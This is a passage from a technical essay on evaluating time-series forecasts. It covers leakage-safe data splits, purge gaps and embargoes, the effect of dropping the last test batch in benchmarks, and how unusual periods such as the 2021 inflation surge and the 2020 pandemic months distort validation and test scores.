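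*TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing forecasting methods under the same conditions, includes such a loader. TFB's *Source code for ts_benchmark.baselines.utils* ends the training data at a border and starts the validation data *L* rows before it, so that validation inputs can include earlier rows from the training period. The code then cuts windows from each block separately, which creates the purge gap without an extra step.

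With 96 days of input, and the same rule at both borders, the exchange-rate data give these counts:

| Horizon (days) | Training windows | Validation windows | Test windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 5,120 | 665 | 1,422 |
| 720 | 4,496 | 41 | 798 |

If validation inputs could not reach back into the training period, the 720-day horizon would have no validation windows, because each window needs 816 days and the validation period has only 760. Even with reach-back, the targets of the 41 validation windows all cover nearly the same 720 days. The test period has room for only two 720-day targets that don't overlap, so the sample at this horizon is very small even though the dataset has 7,588 rows.

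The loader also has to put the eight currencies on a common scale. Ait Yahia and colleagues describe the standard practice of subtracting each series' training-period mean and dividing by its training-period standard deviation. The benchmarks report errors on that scale. Many models then rescale each window using the mean and standard deviation of its own inputs. This also avoids leakage, because the forecaster knows all of those inputs at the forecast origin.

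In the published version of their 2022 review, Hewamalage and colleagues name forecasting papers that appear to have departed from this practice by normalising the whole series before splitting it.

A correct loader does not guarantee a meaningful result. The original Autoformer paper tested Autoformer, a neural network for long-range forecasting, on the exchange rates but left out a "no change" forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues used the same setup and added that forecast. At a horizon of 96 days, "no change" had a mean squared error of 0.078, against 0.149 when they reran Autoformer and 0.197 in the original paper. At 720 days, its error was 0.817, against 1.552 and 1.447.

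Hewamalage and colleagues then examined FiLM, a later model whose developers had reported a score of 0.727 at 720 days, better than the "no change" forecast. Five attempts to reproduce that score gave between 1.100 and 1.491. Hewamalage and colleagues think the original result was probably due to chance, which is plausible because the test contains only two separate outcomes.

### The missing last batch

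To save time, the code feeds windows to a model in batches of, say, 32. The last batch is usually incomplete, and data loaders have an option to discard it. This does little harm in training, because the code normally reshuffles the windows on every pass and leaves out different ones each time. But test windows are usually in time order, so discarding the last batch removes the most recent ones.

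*SparseTSF* (2024) traces the problem to a popular codebase in use since the Informer model appeared in 2021. Qiu and colleagues showed how much it could matter with hourly data from an electricity transformer. Their test period has 2,880 hours and their horizon is 336 hours, which gives 2,545 windows. A batch size of 32 discards 17 of them, and a batch size of 512 discards 497, almost a fifth of the test windows.

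These are the errors they measured for three neural networks with the last batch discarded:

| Batch size | Windows discarded | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

PatchTST appears to improve by 17 percent between the first row and the last. FEDformer is the most accurate on the full test set, but PatchTST overtakes it at a batch size of 64. If only the test set changed between rows, PatchTST's average error on the 497 discarded windows was about 0.72, twice its error on the remaining windows. The larger batches removed the end of the test period, which was much harder to forecast.

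This makes the dates that count toward the reported error depend on batch size, which has nothing to do with forecasting, so two papers with different batch sizes report errors for different periods. It is not leakage, because no future information reaches the model.

Discarding the last incomplete batch affects short economic series more. Qiu and colleagues' benchmark includes FRED-MD, a collection of monthly US macroeconomic series, with 728 months split 70/10/20. Rounded as before, the test period is 145 months, which gives 86 windows at their longest horizon of 60 months. With a batch size of 32, discarding the incomplete batch would remove 22 of those windows, and the test would no longer cover the latest 22 months. With a batch size of 128, no test windows would be left. Qiu and colleagues kept the last batch in their own experiments.

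Others have since turned the option off too. *K²VAE* (2025), which introduces a model for probabilistic forecasts, did so for every method it compared. But in their November 2026 review, which includes an audit of sixteen official code repositories, Ait Yahia and colleagues still list the dropped batch and the context length as two details that change results more than one might expect.

Some newer benchmarks test pretrained models, which may have seen the test values in pretraining no matter where the benchmark splits its own data. *fev-bench* (2025) therefore flags tasks with reported leakage and substitutes other scores for the affected models. As a check, it also recalculates the rankings without the 10 of its 100 tasks that were flagged for at least one of the models compared.

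### Leaving a week between the periods

A purge gap removes training windows whose targets fall too late, but the first test inputs can still come from the training period. An embargo also prevents this by removing a whole stretch of time between the two periods.

*MarathonTS* (Varshavskiy, Shulgin and colleagues, 2026) uses an embargo of 168 hours, or one week. It compares methods for generating long artificial time series by testing how closely each series resembles real data from later periods, and whether models trained on it work on those data. The main results use the last 10,000 hours of each of nine hourly datasets, split 50/25/25. After the two embargoes, 5,000 hours remain for training and 2,332 for each of the later periods.

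They chose 168 hours because it is both the longest horizon and the longest lag in their prediction tasks. The first row of a later period can therefore include lags of up to a full week without using a training value. Inside the training period, they leave another 168-hour gap before the final tenth, and they use that tenth to decide when to stop training the generators.

The extra distance protects against several problems that a purge gap does not. A generator that has memorised the last training week does not score better for reproducing it, because the later data contain none of those hours. An input with the wrong date, or an average that accidentally includes a few later hours, is less likely to bring test values into training. In cross-validation, where some training data come after the test fold, an embargo can also remove training windows whose inputs include test outcomes. Albelali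 and Ahmed recommend a buffer between folds for this reason. For the temperature forecasts three days ahead, removing 12 training windows on each side of a fold would eliminate the overlap.

An embargo does not prevent leakage from statistics calculated on the whole series. To prevent this, Varshavskiy and colleagues also fit the scaler on the training period only and store the thresholds for their prediction tasks in a file. The program rejects the file if it came from a different split.

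In MarathonTS the two gaps take up 336 of 10,000 hours, about 3 percent. Under the same rule, the quarterly example would need a gap of eight quarters at each border, because its inputs are eight quarters long. Taking those quarters from the start of the test period would leave 28 test windows instead of 36, the same number as if inputs were not allowed to reach back before the test period.

An eight-quarter embargo would not make the test independent of the training data either. In a series where nine-tenths of the distance from the average carries over each quarter, 43 percent of it remains after eight quarters, and it takes 22 quarters to fall below a tenth. The purge gap is enough in an ordinary chronological test, and adding the embargo makes the test harder than the real forecasting task. Someone forecasting in early 2015 could have trained on the figures for 2013 and 2014, which the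 embargo withholds.

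## The 2021 inflation surge and unrepresentative periods

A forecaster can remove all leakage and still get a misleading score. The test error estimates a model's future accuracy only if the test period resembles the future. Similarly, settings that do well in the validation period will help in the test period only if the two periods are alike.

Suppose two models have these average squared errors:

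| | Calm quarter | Turbulent quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 4.00 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 9.00 |

In a validation period of 39 calm quarters, B's error is 0.25 and A's is 0.30, so B is chosen. If four of the 39 test quarters are turbulent, B's error rises to 1.15 and A's to only 0.68. A single turbulent quarter in the validation period would have led to choosing A instead.

The quarterly split used earlier, from 1960 to 2024, has this kind of imbalance. The recession counts follow the NBER's dates:

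| Period | Recessions | Months in recession | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 1960Q1–2005Q2 | 7 | 75 of 546 | High inflation of the 1970s, calmer economy from the mid-1980s |
| Validation, 2005Q3–2015Q1 | 1 | 18 of 117 | Financial crisis and slow recovery |
| Test, 2015Q2–2024Q4 | 1 | 2 of 117 | Pandemic, inflation surge from 2021 |

Economists call a period with its own typical behaviour a regime, and a lasting change in that behaviour a structural break. Here the forecaster would choose the model's settings using a validation period with a banking crisis but no sustained high inflation, then test the model on a period that includes a two-month recession and the highest inflation in about forty years.

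### Forecasting 2021 from December 2020

Almost every forecaster missed the 2021 surge. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) examines whether the cause was the type of model or the data used to fit it. Its forecasts start from December 2020 and cover each month of 2021 without updating. They predict the monthly change in US consumer prices at an annual rate, which averaged 6.93 percent that year.

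The benchmark is an ARMA(1,1) model, which forecasts inflation from the previous month's inflation and the previous month's forecast error:

*y*ₜ = α + ρ*y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁.

Beyond the first month, the forecast moves steadily towards a long-run average of α/(1 − ρ). The model fitted on January 1960 to December 2020 has α = 0.49 and ρ = 0.86, which gives an average of 3.5 percent. The model fitted on 1973 to 1980 alone has α = 0.83 and ρ = 0.90, which gives 8.3 percent.

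The full sample already includes the 1970s, but the years 1973 to 1980 supply only 96 of its 732 months. Decades of low, stable inflation after the mid-1980s outweigh them. Stevanović tried three ways of giving the earlier experience more influence:

- **Similarity.** Refit the model on 1973 to 1980 only.
- **Intercept correction.** Keep the original parameters, but add the errors that the same type of model made when forecasting February 1978 to January 1979. A "robust" version adds the average error from 96 forecast origins between 1973 and 1980.
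- **Kernel weighting.** Give each past month a weight that depends on how closely its oil-price growth matches that of December 2020.

The unadjusted competing models included a Markov-switching model, which estimates the probability of being in a high- or low-inflation regime, and a model whose parameters drift over time. Stevanović also averaged the forecasts of five machine-learning models, which used about 128 economic series.

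| Method | Average forecast for 2021 (%) | Average monthly miss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept correction | 6.83 | 2.8 |
| Similarity | 6.19 | 2.1 |
| Kernel weighting | 7.82 | 1.9 |
| Robust intercept correction | 5.00 | 2.6 |
| ARMA, full sample | 3.52 | 3.5 |
| Markov-switching | 3.29 | 3.8 |
| Machine-learning average | 3.00 | 4.2 |
| Drifting parameters | 1.73 | 5.3 |

The last column shows the average size of the twelve monthly errors. By that measure, the intercept correction is the least accurate of the four adjusted methods. Its annual average is almost exact because its monthly errors largely cancelled out: it was 5.4 points too low in June, for example, and 4.9 too high in August. All four adjusted methods still beat every unadjusted one on both measures.

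Flexible models also failed to predict the surge. The Markov-switching model gave high inflation a negligible probability in December 2020 because recent data showed no sign of it. The drifting-parameter model adjusted to the falling prices of early 2020, which moved its forecasts in the wrong direction.

Tuning the machine-learning models posed a similar difficulty. Stevanović chose their settings by five-fold cross-validation with expanding training samples, always validating on later dates than the training data. For ridge regression and LASSO, which penalise large coefficients, the search covered 500 penalty strengths. Stevanović fixed the neural network's layers and learning rate in advance.

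This order keeps future data out of each fold's training set, but it cannot make the folds resemble 2021. If the data were split into six equal blocks and the first were used only for training, validation would begin in March 1970. Only one of the five validation blocks would cover most of the 1970s, and the last three would run from July 1990 to December 2020. Choosing settings by their average validation error would therefore mostly favor those that suit low inflation.

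### How much hindsight the 1970s comparison needed

These results support the idea that the mix of past data matters more than the choice of model. They are weaker evidence that a forecaster could have known which past data to use. Stevanović, who had lived through Yugoslavia's hyperinflation, first made the 1970s comparison in May 2021, when published figures already showed a sharp rise in consumer prices in March.

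The study argues that the comparison was available in December 2020, because oil prices were recovering, monetary and fiscal policy were loose, and supply chains were under strain. It cites the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Global Supply Chain Pressure Index as evidence of the supply strain. The bank first published that index in January 2022, so a forecaster in December 2020 could not have used it, though reports of shipping delays and rising freight costs were already public.

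The forecast also depends heavily on the choice of episode. Intercept corrections based on 1974 or 1975 produce negative inflation forecasts for 2021, because inflation fell after the first oil shock. Those based on forecast origins from September 1977 to April 1979 give between 6 and 8 percent. The similarity method varies less, and 34 of 56 combinations of start and end years give 5.5 to 8.5 percent. But the same 1973–1980 sample gave 6.19 percent in one software implementation and 7.69 percent in another.

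As a further check, Stevanović forecast 1979 inflation from December 1978, using the first oil shock as the comparison. Actual inflation averaged 12.45 percent. The unadjusted model forecast 8.00 percent, the similarity method 9.08 and the intercept correction 12.92. Kernel weighting forecast only 7.71 percent because oil prices were rising slowly at the end of 1978. The intercept correction's monthly forecasts ranged from 4.3 to 25.8 percent, so its average was again accurate only because errors cancelled.

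Stevanović also applied the methods to eight other US price indices for 2021. The similarity method came closest for five, kernel weighting for two and the intercept correction for one. The same surge affected all eight indices, so these are not independent tests. For consumer prices excluding food and energy, kernel weighting forecast 2.21 percent, close to the unadjusted forecast of 2.18 percent and well below the actual 5.34 percent.

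Household surveys suggest that personal experience can have a similar effect. In February 2021, the median American over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, compared with 3.0 percent for those under 40. The gap reached almost 2 percentage points by mid-year. But older people had already expected about half a point more before 2020, and the survey cannot separate the effect of memories of the 1970s from that of other differences between age groups.

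To isolate the effect of experience, Stevanović gave two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, identical economic data and asked them to forecast inflation as economists with different careers. With January 2021 data, the "experienced" economist, who remembered the 1970s, forecast 3.87 percent on average, and the "young" one forecast 2.42 percent. By October the gap had shrunk to 0.38 percentage points. Both models had trained on text from after 2021, so the forecasts are contaminated. The gap shows the effect of experience only if that knowledge raised both forecasts equally, but a prompt about the 1970s might have led the models to use more of what they had learned about 2021.

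### The fall in volatility after the mid-1980s

The low inflation that dominates Stevanović's sample was part of a wider change. Quarterly US GDP growth became roughly half as variable from about 1984, the start of a calmer period that economists call the Great Moderation. A model trained on data from one side of this break can badly misestimate uncertainty on the other.

Suppose the typical forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 point before 1984 and 0.5 afterwards, and is normally distributed. These are the results for a 90 percent forecast interval:

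| Training data | Interval | Coverage in calm years | Coverage in volatile years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1984 only | ±1.64 | 99.9% | 90% |
| After 1984 only | ±0.82 | 90% | 59% |
| 1960Q1–2005Q2 | ±1.32 | 99% | 81% |

The pooled training period contains 96 quarters from before 1984 and 86 from after. The interval estimated from it is too wide for the calm years and too narrow for the volatile ones.

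The break can also affect the point forecasts. In a regression, observations with larger swings in the inputs have more influence on the estimated coefficients. If the inputs also became half as variable, the quarters before 1984 would make up 53 percent of the training period but supply about 82 percent of the variation the model learns from. The coefficients would then mostly describe the pre-1984 economy.

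A lower test error after 1984 may also reflect a period that was easier to forecast rather than a better model. Comparing the model's error with that of a simple forecast over the same dates helps distinguish the two.

### The extreme months of 2020

In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points, around a hundred times its usual monthly change. Forecasters have since had to decide how to treat such months in the training data, and the main options are to keep them, drop them or give them less weight.

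Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, studied the problem with a vector autoregression (VAR), which forecasts several series together from the past values of all of them. Their data covered employment, unemployment, consumption and prices over the 378 months from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated the last three months like any others, the model's estimated responses to a rise in unemployment became explosive.

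The case for keeping the data is that the pandemic may have permanently changed how the economy works, making the newest months the most relevant. Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, accept this reasoning in principle but find no benefit from including the pandemic data in their forecasts for the second quarter of 2020. In May, the model fitted on all available data forecast that GDP would be more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level by the end of the year. The same model fitted on data to January 2020 forecast that it would be about 20 percent below, which was also far too pessimistic.

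Lenza and Primiceri prefer to reduce the weight of the extreme months. They multiply the usual size of the economic shocks by a factor *s*, which equals 1 before March 2020. They estimated *s* at about 17 for March, 70 for April and 20 for May. To fit the model, they divide each month's data by its *s*, so a squared error in April counts 1/4,900 as much as one in a normal month. Diebold (2020) also argued for heavy down-weighting, calling the pandemic recession "a massive burst of noise" in certain respects.

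With weights that small, the estimated coefficients are almost the same as if the months had been dropped. The forecast intervals differ because Lenza and Primiceri assume that the extra volatility fades by 20 percent a month after May, whereas dropping the extreme months implies that normal volatility returns at once. They wrote in 2020 that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), they wrote only that it "may" do so.

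Schorfheide and Song argue for dropping the pandemic months when estimating a model. They published forecasts from April 2020 to August 2021, using eleven monthly and quarterly series and a model fitted on data from 1964 to January 2020. The model had no adjustment for the pandemic, but each forecast started from the latest figures. It did poorly at first, forecasting in April that second-quarter unemployment would be 5.2 percent, when the actual figure was 13.1. From July onwards, its forecasts were about as accurate as the median of a survey of professional forecasters.

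For the 2021 forecasts, Schorfheide and Song compared four treatments of the data: keeping all observations, ending the sample in January 2020, omitting only March to June 2020, and down-weighting the pandemic observations as Lenza and Primiceri proposed. The central forecasts were mostly similar, but down-weighting produced intervals that Schorfheide and Song considered unreasonably wide, especially for GDP, because the extra volatility faded too slowly. If shocks were 20 times their normal size in May 2020 and that factor fell by 20 percent a month, they would still be about four times their normal size in January 2021.

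They advise omitting March to June 2020 and including the later months. This rule is reasonable for a model fitted today, but a forecaster replaying May 2020 could not apply it, because nobody knew then that the extreme period would end in June.

Another option is to model the disturbance directly. *Time Series Estimation of the Dynamic Effects of Disaster-Type Shock* (2021) considers adding a Covid health indicator to the VAR, and *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates a separate Covid factor from the eight quarters of 2020 and 2021.

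Dropping a quarter from the data has wider effects when a model learns from windows. In the quarterly example, with eight quarters of inputs and a four-quarter target, the first two quarters of 2020 appear in 13 windows. They are among the targets in five windows and appear only as inputs in the other eight. Removing them as targets stops the model from learning to reproduce the collapse, but those eight windows still contain extreme inputs.

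In the 1960–2024 split, all 13 windows are in the test period, so the forecaster must also decide how to score them. Schorfheide and Song recommend assessing the first months of the pandemic separately. Their April 2020 error for unemployment was 7.9 points. If 35 other forecasts each had an error of 0.5, this one would raise the root mean squared error from 0.50 to 1.41 and account for 88 percent of the total squared error. The ranking of models could then depend almost entirely on one quarter.

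Reporting the score both with and without those months avoids this problem. The score without them is probably a better guide to ordinary years. The score with them shows how badly the model can fail in a crisis, which matters to anyone relying on it during one.

### How far back to train

Long training samples contain more recessions and more kinds of inflation, while short ones are closer to the current economy. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which to use, even for the same country. Schorfheide and Song start their sample in 1964, while Lenza and Primiceri start theirs in December 1988 because earlier research found that inflation had become less responsive to economic activity since the 1990s.

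A break does not always make the older data useless. Suppose average GDP growth changed 20 quarters ago, and quarterly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The forecaster wants to estimate the new average. Adding *m* quarters from before a change of size *d* gives an expected squared error of

[*dm*/(20 + *m*)]² + 4/(20 + *m*).

The first term is the bias from using old data, and the second is the noise.

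| Older quarters added | Error if growth changed by 0.5 points | Error if growth changed by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

Some old data help after the smaller change but do harm after the larger one. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show more generally that including data from before a break can be optimal. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* adds that the best window length depends on the break's size and direction and on which parameters changed.

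In practice, the forecaster knows neither the size of the break nor its date. *Rolling window selection for out-of-sample forecasting with time-varying parameters* (Inoue, Jin and Rossi, 2014) proposes a two-step rule for choosing the length of the estimation sample. The forecaster first tests whether the parameters have changed, and uses all the data if the test finds no change. Otherwise, they make a reference forecast from a regression whose parameters can follow a trend, then pick the sample length whose ordinary forecast comes closest to it.

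In one version of the rule, a forecaster with 182 quarters of data would search sample lengths from about 48 to 128 quarters. Inoue and colleagues tested their method on US forecasts from 1984 to 2014, against a fixed rolling estimation sample of 40 quarters. The method often reduced the root mean squared error for output growth, by 1.3 to 7.7 percent. It rarely helped with inflation at short horizons, probably because the parameters of those models were more stable. It did less well in the 2007–09 recession, because the method assumes gradual change and the period contained an extreme observation.

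Hall, Tavlas and colleagues, in *Inflation forecasting with rolling windows*, likewise found little advantage in popular methods for varying the sample length when inflation was stationary (tending to return to a stable average) or non-stationary throughout. Inoue and Rossi, in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warn that searching for the best length by repeating a test across many lengths can produce a good result by chance. The length is a hyperparameter, so the forecaster should choose it before looking at the test period.

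Changing the start date would not have solved the problem in 2021. A 30-year sample ending in December 2020 contains no data from the 1970s. One that starts in 1973 includes the high-inflation years from 1973 to 1980, but they make up only 17 percent of its months. Schorfheide and Song's sample went back to 1964, and in late 2020 their model still forecast inflation of around 2 percent throughout 2021. Stevanović's similarity method avoided this dilution by skipping the four decades in between, but the forecaster had to decide in advance that the 1970s were the right comparison.

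### Why one split cannot balance the regimes

When examples are independent of each other, a researcher can use stratified sampling to make the training, validation and test sets similar. If 14 percent of patients in a medical dataset have a disease, the researcher splits the patients with the disease and those without it separately, so that about 14 percent of the patients in each set have it.

A chronological split cannot ensure that recessions are spread evenly across the training, validation and test periods, because they come in blocks and each date can belong to only one period. In the 1960–2024 split, recessions made up 14 percent of the training months, 15 percent of the validation months and 2 percent of the test months. High inflation is even harder to balance because it came in one long episode from the late 1960s to the early 1980s and another from 2021. To include some in all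 three periods, the forecaster would have to split one of the episodes. Moving the split dates can change the balance, but it also gives the forecaster another choice that could affect the result.

Testing from many forecast origins covers more regimes while keeping the time order. If the estimation sample starts with the 40 quarters from 1960 to 1969 and then expands, four-quarter forecasts could be made from 217 origins, running from the end of 1969 to the end of 2023. Their targets would include eight of the nine recessions and both inflation episodes. The first models would be trained on only about 10 years of data, so their errors may be a poor guide to the errors of a model trained on 60 years.

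It also helps to report errors for each subperiod, because an average can hide a change in which model works best. Inoue and colleagues cite research by Stock and Watson in which adding the gap between long- and short-term interest rates to a simple model improved forecasts of US output growth from 1971 to 1984 but made them worse afterwards.

Some researchers go further and fit a separate model to each subperiod. Rosseti, Caravaggio and colleagues (2026), in *A study on healthcare expenditure in Italian regions via Symbolic Regression*, split their data for 1997 to 2019 into periods before, during and after the financial crisis, each with its own chronological training and test years, and also kept one split of the full span. Separate models let them see whether the factors that predict health spending change, but each model has only part of the 23 years of data.

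Subperiod errors also let a forecaster adjust for an unusual test period. Model B at the start of this section has an average squared error of 0.25 in calm quarters and 9.00 in turbulent ones. If the forecaster expects 14 percent of future quarters to be turbulent, the expected squared error is 0.86 × 0.25 + 0.14 × 9.00 = 1.48. The forecaster can calculate this even if the test period contained only one or two turbulent quarters, but the 9.00 is less reliable when it is based on so few observations, and the next crisis may be of a different kind.

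## Forecasting US unemployment with separate validation and test decades

With monthly data, a forecaster can make the validation and test periods long enough for each to contain several recessions. Chi and colleagues did this when forecasting the monthly change in the US unemployment rate. They chose their model's settings using forecasts for 1980 to 1999, then tested it on forecasts from 2000 onwards. By the NBER's dates, each period has three recessions, totalling 30 months in the first and 28 in the second.

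Their inputs are 130 monthly series that start in February 1960. The model is a small neural network that forecasts quantiles instead of a single value. The 95 percent quantile, for example, is the number that the change in unemployment should exceed in only one month out of twenty. For an outcome *y* and a forecast *q* of the quantile τ, the loss is

*L*(*y*, *q*) = τ(*y* − *q*) if *y* ≥ *q*, and (1 − τ)(*q* − *y*) if *y* < *q*.

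At τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.285 when the outcome is 0.3 points above the forecast, but only 0.015 when it is 0.3 points below. Average loss is therefore lowest when outcomes exceed the forecast 5 percent of the time.

### The procedure, month by month

The settings are the network's design (ψ) and the strength of its penalty on large weights (λ). The network can have zero, one or two hidden layers, with two, four or eight units each and one of three activation functions (the linear or nonlinear function that produces each unit's output). With 40 penalty strengths, there are (1 + 2 × 3 × 3) × 40 = 760 distinct candidates for each quantile.

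In the steps below, *T*₁ is January 1980, *T*₂ is December 1999 and *T*₃ is January 2024.

1. Pick a quantile and a candidate setting (ψ, λ).
2. At the forecast origin *T*, starting with *T*₁, fit the weights θ on every example whose target is already known. This means minimising Σ *L*(*y*ₜ₊ₕ, *f*(*x*ₜ; θ)) + λ‖θ‖² over *t* = 1 to *T* − *h*, where *x*ₜ holds the predictors for month *t*.
3. Use the fitted weights and the latest predictors to forecast the quantile for month *T* + *h*.
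4. Move the origin forward one month, refit the weights and forecast again, until the target reaches *T*₂.
5. Add up the losses for targets from *T*₁ + *h* to *T*₂. Repeat for every candidate and keep the setting with the smallest total.
6. Freeze that setting. Keep refitting the weights each month, and add up the losses for targets from *T*₂ + *h* to *T*₃. This is the test score.

At a one-month horizon, there are 239 validation forecasts and 289 test forecasts. The estimation sample expands from 239 examples in January 1980 to 766 in December 2023.

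Chi and colleagues give inconsistent dates. They say their data end in January 2024 but the test ends in December 2024. They also set *T*₂ to January 2000 but describe December 1999 as the last validation target. The counts here use December 1999 and January 2024.

Freezing the settings saves much computation. Validation requires 239 fits for each of the 760 candidates, or 181,640 in total, while the test requires only 289 fits of the winner. Chi and colleagues start each month's weights from the previous month's to speed up fitting. This causes no leakage because those weights came from earlier data.

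A forecaster could also choose the settings again every year, using only the outcomes known by then, or choose them by cross-validation, using folds of the training data. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues, 2020) studies cross-validation separately from three other features of machine learning.

### What changes at a horizon of one year

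Chi and colleagues assign each forecast to a period by its target date, since the outcome on that date determines the forecast's loss. A one-month-ahead forecast made in December 1999 for January 2000 therefore belongs to the test period. It can use the frozen settings because, ignoring publication delays, the last validation outcome is already known in December 1999.

At *h* = 12, the target date alone is not enough. A forecast for June 2000 has its target in the test period, but the forecaster makes it in June 1999. The frozen settings depend partly on unemployment from July to December 1999, which nobody knew at that point. The same is true of every forecast made from January to November 1999:

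| Forecast made | Target | Use |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 to December 1998 | January 1981 to December 1999 | Validation (228 forecasts) |
| January to November 1999 | January to November 2000 | Leave out (11) |
| December 1999 to January 2023 | December 2000 to January 2024 | Test (278) |

Chi and colleagues describe the test period as starting immediately after *T*₂, which would include the 11 forecasts in the middle row. Their formula, which is the version to follow, starts it at *T*₂ + *h* and excludes them. A forecaster who wants to keep those 11 forecasts could choose settings separately for each one, using only the validation outcomes known at that forecast's origin.

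This gap is separate from the purge gap in the training data, which step 2 already handles because its sum stops at *t* = *T* − *h*.

### How much better the validation score looked

As the earlier example with twenty settings showed, the winning validation score is usually too good. Here, the forecast for February 1980 uses a penalty that won partly because of how it performed in 1999. In symbols, if *V* is a candidate's measured validation loss, then

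E[min *V*] ≤ min E[*V*].

Chi and colleagues expect the resulting gap between validation and test to be small when there are few settings to choose from and the economy has not changed much.

They reduced the number of choices by ranking the candidates on a single scale of complexity. A candidate's complexity is the variance of its fitted forecasts on data up to January 1980, divided by the variance without any penalty. It ranges from 0, where the forecast is always the historical quantile, which is also the baseline, to 1, where there is no penalty. They took one representative setting at each step of 0.1 from 0 to 1, which left only eleven models per quantile to choose from in the validation period.

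The table, calculated from the losses that Chi and colleagues report, shows how much the chosen models reduced the baseline's loss. The last column gives the largest reduction at any complexity level, which a forecaster could identify only after seeing the test results.

| Quantile (%) | Complexity chosen | Validation gain (%) | Test gain (%) | Best test gain in hindsight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
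| 5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| 75 | 0.3 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 19.5 | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| 95 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.4 | 28.7 |

The gain shrank at six of the seven quantiles and rose at the 90 percent quantile, and the average gain fell from 10.4 to 8.7 percent. Look-ahead bias could explain the declines but not the rise. However, the economy also differed between the two periods, and the change at any one quantile is small enough to be due to chance.

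The raw losses alone would not have shown this. The chosen model's loss was lower in the test period than in validation at every quantile, but the baseline's loss also fell, by 11 to 22 percent. By this measure, unemployment was easier to forecast after 2000, even with April 2020 included.

The predictors helped most with large rises in unemployment. In validation, the gains at the 75, 90 and 95 percent quantiles were all more than 2.5 times their standard errors, but those standard errors don't account for the models having been chosen by a search. In the test, only the gain at 95 percent was more than twice its standard error. At the lower quantiles, a constant forecast did almost as well.

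Too much complexity raised the loss more than a slightly wrong choice of penalty did. Without any penalty, the loss at the median was 26 percent above the baseline in validation and 50 percent above it in the test. The best penalty levels were mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 in both periods, which is good evidence that the validation period was useful for choosing the penalty.

### What nonlinearity added

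Chi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with only linear networks and got almost the same forecasts. At the 95 percent quantile, the linear model chosen in validation reduced the test loss by 28 percent, compared with 17 percent for the flexible one. At the 90 percent quantile, the flexible model reduced it by 25 percent and the linear model by 22 percent. They also report that the two models gave similar forecasts for unemployment a year ahead and for industrial production.

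The linear model also had the lower validation loss at the 95 percent quantile. The flexible search included linear networks, so its loss could not have been higher if it had found the best of all its candidates. It probably missed the best one because, as a shortcut, it kept only one setting per complexity level, the one with the closest complexity rather than the lowest loss. Chi and colleagues say a full search gave very similar results.

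Goulet Coulombe and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, calling nonlinearity "the true game changer". The two findings may not conflict, because Chi and colleagues tested networks with at most two layers of eight units, so their result is weak evidence about other nonlinear methods.

### A rolling sample with no validation period

Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, used two designs for different purposes. The first split 798 months once, into 399 for training and 399 for testing. They gradually increased the number of parameters and plotted the test error. The error rose sharply as the number of parameters approached 399, where the model can fit every training month exactly, and then fell for a second time, which gives "double descent" its name.

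One split is enough to show the shape of that curve, but the error at its lowest point would not be a sound estimate of the model's accuracy, because the same test months would have been used to choose that point. Carriero and colleagues assess forecast accuracy in their second design, which uses a rolling estimation sample of 120 months.

| | Chi and colleagues | Carriero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
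| Estimation sample, one month ahead | Expanding, 239 to 766 examples | Rolling, 120 examples |
| Settings | Chosen on 1980–1999, then frozen | Calculated again at each origin |
| Scaling of the data | Period not stated | Recalculated at each origin |
| Forecasts in the final score | 289 | 681 |

They have no validation period because they calculate the settings from the estimation sample. At each origin, a statistical criterion sets the number of factors, which are a few combined series that summarise the movements of about 120 others. The penalty is calculated from the variation that the factors leave unexplained. All the forecasts from February 1969 to October 2025 can therefore count towards the final score. The length of 120 months is still a setting, however.

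Unusual months also affect the two schemes differently. In a forecast made in December 2023, April 2020 is one of 766 training targets in the expanding sample and one of 120 in the rolling sample. It will stay in the rolling sample until March 2030.

Carriero and colleagues are clearly more careful about scaling. Chi and colleagues say that they normalised all the data but don't say which months they used for the means and standard deviations. If they used the whole sample, a small amount of future information entered every forecast.

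Carriero and colleagues compared a standard factor model with one that gives more weight to past months when the factors had similar values. The second model had the lower error for 92 percent of the series one month ahead and 99 percent a year ahead, though the average improvement at one month was only about 1 percent. It also had the lower error for 89 to 94 percent of series in each of three subperiods, so no single episode explains the result.

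The paper describes its training targets inconsistently. In its account of the design, the last training input comes from month *t* − *h*, so the last target is month *t*, the forecast origin. But its formula for the second model lists targets up to *t* + *h*, which includes the value the model is supposed to forecast. This is probably a slip in the notation, but it is worth checking against the code, because the average gain is small and a leak of this kind would help most with persistent series, where the gains were largest.

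### Refitting on the validation years

After choosing the settings, a forecaster with a fixed split can, and usually should, refit the model on the training and validation periods together, as in the quarterly example. Without the refit, the model here would forecast 2000 onwards with weights estimated on data that end in January 1980.

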